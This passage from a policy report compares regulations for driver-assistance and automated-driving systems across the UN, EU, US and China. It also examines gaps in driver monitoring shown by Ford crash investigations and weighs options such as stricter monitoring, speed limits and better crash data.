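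The regulation also covers failures and "system boundaries", the limits within which the manufacturer has designed the system to help. But its provisions on boundaries apply when the system detects that it has reached one. Similarly, the regulation defines a system as "active" when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. If fog blocks the camera's view and the software doesn't detect the fog, the system still counts as active under this definition.

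Where the rules say a system "shall aim to" do something, UNECE generally expects the system to meet the requirement but accepts that circumstances may prevent this. Where they say "shall be designed to", authorities mainly assess the design, because performance is hard to test directly. Manufacturers must also declare what their systems can detect, and must monitor the systems once they are on the road. However, an event counts as "safety-critical" only if there is a collision that injures someone or deploys an airbag or similar device, so a system's failure to detect a truck doesn't count if the driver avoids the collision.

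### A worldwide regulation for automated driving

In June 2026, the UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The main one for countries that approve cars under UN rules is draft UN Regulation No 185, which wasn't yet in force in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UNECE working group behind the regulation told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

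The forum also adopted a parallel text for a second group of countries, including the United States and China. That text becomes binding only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley. Even under Regulation 185, approval does not automatically allow a vehicle on public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

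The regulation will require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation relies less on tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

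A June amendment to the parallel text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using a backup component, performing a fallback manoeuvre or removing some automated functions.

Unlike a simple duty to warn, a safety case can cover errors that the car never notices. A manufacturer could run the software on recorded drives, have people mark the vehicles it missed, and estimate how often such misses would cause a crash. But the quality of this evidence depends on the recordings and on how closely the authority examines them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

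The European Union applies UN regulations when it approves cars and adds rules of its own. Since July 2026, all new cars must have a system that warns distracted drivers during both manual and assisted driving, according to the NTSB. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, exempt them from monitoring whether a driver is available, because they have no driver.

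### When the system hasn't detected the error

A rule that requires an automated driving system to warn the driver or stop when it detects a failure does not apply to failures the system doesn't detect. If the software misclassifies a white trailer as open sky and doesn't detect the error, the car can hit the trailer at full speed without breaking that rule, though it may break others.

Stricter warning deadlines don't help with errors the car fails to detect. If a car detects one in ten of its dangerous perception errors, the other nine will come without a warning, even if it signals each detected error immediately. A rule that requires warnings only for detected failures may also discourage better self-monitoring. A car with a monitor for missed objects will detect more failures than a competitor's car without one, and each detected failure may require it to interrupt the driver or stop.

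Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring a result they can measure from outside the car. For example, a rule could require the car to brake for a stationary vehicle at a given speed, whatever its software registers. If the software misses the vehicle without reporting an error, the car still fails the test. But such a rule covers only the obstacles and conditions the regulator thought to include.

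### Rules in the United States

The new US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, takes this second approach. NHTSA issued it in 2024, and most new cars must comply by 1 September 2029. According to the NTSB, it requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, including at night with low-beam headlights. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the brakes only have to activate. The standard sets no minimum reduction in speed in that range, so very late braking at 75 mph could be enough to comply.

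The standard's vehicle tests are based on three kinds of rear-end crash, so a car could pass them all without being able to detect a trailer crossing its path, like the trailers in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. The standard does cover pedestrians crossing the road, so NHTSA evidently accepts that cars can respond to some things crossing their path.

FMVSS 127 also requires the braking system to detect its own malfunctions, including those caused by blocked sensors, and to show the driver a warning light. This self-monitoring requirement covers only the condition of the equipment.

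No comparable federal standard covers driver assistance as a whole. According to the NTSB, the US Department of Transportation has published four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, all about Levels 3 to 5. In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA invited comments on an update to its guidance on automated driving systems, but that guidance is voluntary.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Vehicle Code requires an automated car to alert its operator when it detects a failure of the technology, and to be able to stop completely if the operator doesn't take control. Arizona requires companies to state in writing that a driverless car will bring itself to a safe state if a failure leaves it unable to drive. Neither duty would apply to a car that had misread a pedestrian and detected nothing wrong.

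### China's mandatory standard

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for cars with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed, and proposed applying it to new models from 1 January 2027. The draft would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Carmakers can't sell a model in China that fails a mandatory standard, so such a rule would have more force than American guidance.

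The table compares the main duties. "Fallback" means what the car does if no human takes over.

| Rule | Must the car detect its own failures? | Warning | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, Level 2 | No, the driver must notice them | None required | None required |
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | It must respond to those it detects | Mainly about the driver's attention | Complete stop if the driver ignores the warnings |
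| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 | Yes, through self-checks | Normally at least 10 seconds before the fallback begins | Gradual stop |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, Levels 3 to 5 | The manufacturer must show that the system is safe enough | Depends on whether a human is there to take over | Depends on the design |
| FMVSS 127, emergency braking | Yes, for malfunctions and blocked sensors | Collision warning, and a light for malfunctions | Automatic braking |
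| California Vehicle Code, automated cars | It must respond to those it detects | Alert to the operator | Complete stop |

### Monitoring the driver instead

Since a Level 2 car may not detect its own mistakes, regulators and investigators have concentrated on making sure the driver is watching. The older way to monitor drivers is to measure torque, the small turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. This method is cheap, but it produces many alerts and is easy to fool, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. In a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), which the NTSB cites, drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

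A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of attention than steering-wheel torque, because it can estimate where the driver is looking. The NTSB considers Ford's use of a camera an improvement over monitoring torque alone. But both Ford crashes showed that a driver can pass the camera's check without watching the road.

#### Glances that reset the timer

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced ahead after each one, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance ahead restarted Ford's timer. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for dashboard devices accept for a single glance.

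The driver's behaviour over a longer period was much more revealing. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP expects cars with top ratings to detect this kind of behaviour.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
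| Look ahead that resets the timer | As little as 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The stricter criteria would probably have helped in San Antonio. Under the three-second rule, the alert that sounded eight seconds before impact would have sounded earlier. The ten-second total might have triggered another alert, unless the driver had reset the count by looking ahead for two full seconds. But he had not responded properly to the two alerts he did get.

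#### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. A stored image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated this in another Mach-E with a driver in the same position. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways above the wheel, the system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

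The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. Looking at a phone there requires nearly the same eye and head position as looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have used her phone without getting an alert. A second camera with a view of the driver's hands, or software that recognizes the posture of somebody holding a phone, might solve this.

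Even perfect gaze tracking would be limited, because monitoring can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road, as UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171. In the Volvo experiments, for example, the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle.

### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it can't make rules. It has asked for similar changes since the Williston crash, with mixed results. The table gives the response to each request as the NTSB last described it in its 2020 and 2026 reports.

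| Year | Request | Addressed to | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Tesla and five other carmakers | Acceptable from five; Tesla had not formally replied by January 2020 |
| 2017 | Check that carmakers build in these restrictions | NHTSA | No plans to do so |
| 2017 | Measure driver engagement more effectively | The same six carmakers | Acceptable from five, unacceptable from one |
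| 2017 | Define and capture data on automated control, and report crashes and miles | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Unacceptable; the NTSB closed the requests in 2026 and replaced them |
| 2020 | Develop standards for driver monitoring, then require it | NHTSA; SAE International for the standards | NHTSA did research but set no standard; SAE International didn't respond |

In March 2026, the NTSB issued six new recommendations. It wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight. It also wants Level 2 cars to record more data and to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, and it asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and do more to limit speeding. In letters dated 14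 April, the NTSB (2026) requested replies within 90 days.

The NTSB does not ask in any of the six for software that detects its own missed objects. This is probably realistic, given how many false alarms the published methods produce, but under the NTSB's programme the driver would still have to catch failures the system does not signal.

### The options and what they would cost

#### Stricter driver monitoring

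This is one of the cheapest changes for cars that already have a driver-facing camera, because much of it needs only new software. Carmakers have to fit distraction warnings in cars they sell in Europe anyway. The main objections are that drivers dislike frequent alerts and that a camera pointed at the face is intrusive. Drivers may also learn to get around a stricter test, as they did with the torque sensor.

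Carmakers could instead give the driver more to do. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let the driver share the steering. The car holds its lane less precisely, and the driver can feel this, which discourages overreliance. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, so carmakers would have to give up the hands-free driving they advertise.

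#### Limits on where the system works

Automakers can use maps to keep driver assistance from operating on roads with crossing traffic. Ford already restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, which suggests that such a limit is practical. It would have kept Autopilot from operating at the Williston and Delray Beach crash sites, but it would not have stopped Ford's system from operating in San Antonio or Philadelphia, where the cars were on approved highways.

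Drivers would lose the feature on many roads where they now use it. There is only weak evidence that this would make them less safe, though a carmaker might argue that it would. An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which the NTSB cites, found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

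#### Mandatory degradation alerts

A regulator could require cars to alert the driver within a set time when glare, fog or dirt impairs the cameras. Testers could check this from outside by shining a bright light into a camera or covering part of its lens, then timing the alert. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms, or carmakers could pass by making their cars warn constantly. Tesla's move to a quieter alert suggests that it is hard to make such warnings both noticeable and tolerable. These alerts would not warn the driver when the system misses a truck in a clear image.

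#### Lower speeds

Lower speeds give the software and the driver more time to react. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop from 80 mph, the limit for Ford's hands-free mode, but 55 metres from 62 mph. Ford's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, a speed the NTSB calls clearly excessive. A car would need about 180 metres to stop from that speed.

A cap at 62 mph would match the highest speed at which FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid a collision. But it could leave a car travelling well below the speed of other traffic, which creates its own risk, and impatient drivers may switch the system off. A limit tied to the posted speed is easier to defend, but it has to stay close to that speed. Ford's speed assistance lets drivers set a cruise speed up to 20 mph over the posted limit. Even if it had been on in Philadelphia, the car could have gone 65 mph through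 the 45 mph work zone.

#### Better crash data

Recording more data could show whether the software had registered anything before a crash, though it wouldn't prevent that crash. In 2024, NHTSA extended the recording period for crash recorders from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from 2 to 10 readings a second, but it doesn't require any data on automation. According to the NTSB, NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. The EU already requires recorders to capture the state of safety systems before a crash.

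The NTSB's proposed minimum data would cover whether the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and which faults it recorded. This would have settled whether a collision warning sounded in San Antonio. But the data wouldn't include the objects that the software detected or its confidence in them, so investigators still couldn't tell whether the software missed a truck or detected it and discarded the detection.

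Images would help fill this gap. A May 2026 amendment to the global text on automated driving systems, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specifies recording from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Ford's module in Philadelphia covered only the last two seconds before impact. Recording video alongside the software's detections would let investigators compare what was in view with what the software registered. The drawbacks are the storage needed, the loss of privacy for people on the street and the disclosure of details that carmakers regard as trade secrets.

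#### No reliance on a human

Regulators could also refuse to approve any system that takes over the steering but needs a human to catch its errors. Carmakers would then have to offer either ordinary driving with emergency braking as a backup, or automation that handles its own failures. This would remove the confusion about who must watch the road. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

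Allowing only automation that needs no supervision would be a major loss for drivers who like the convenience of supervised systems and for carmakers that have sold them to millions of people. Unsupervised automation also requires more sensors, backup equipment and often remote staff. It can still make perception errors, so the regulator has to be satisfied beforehand that dangerous ones are rare enough.
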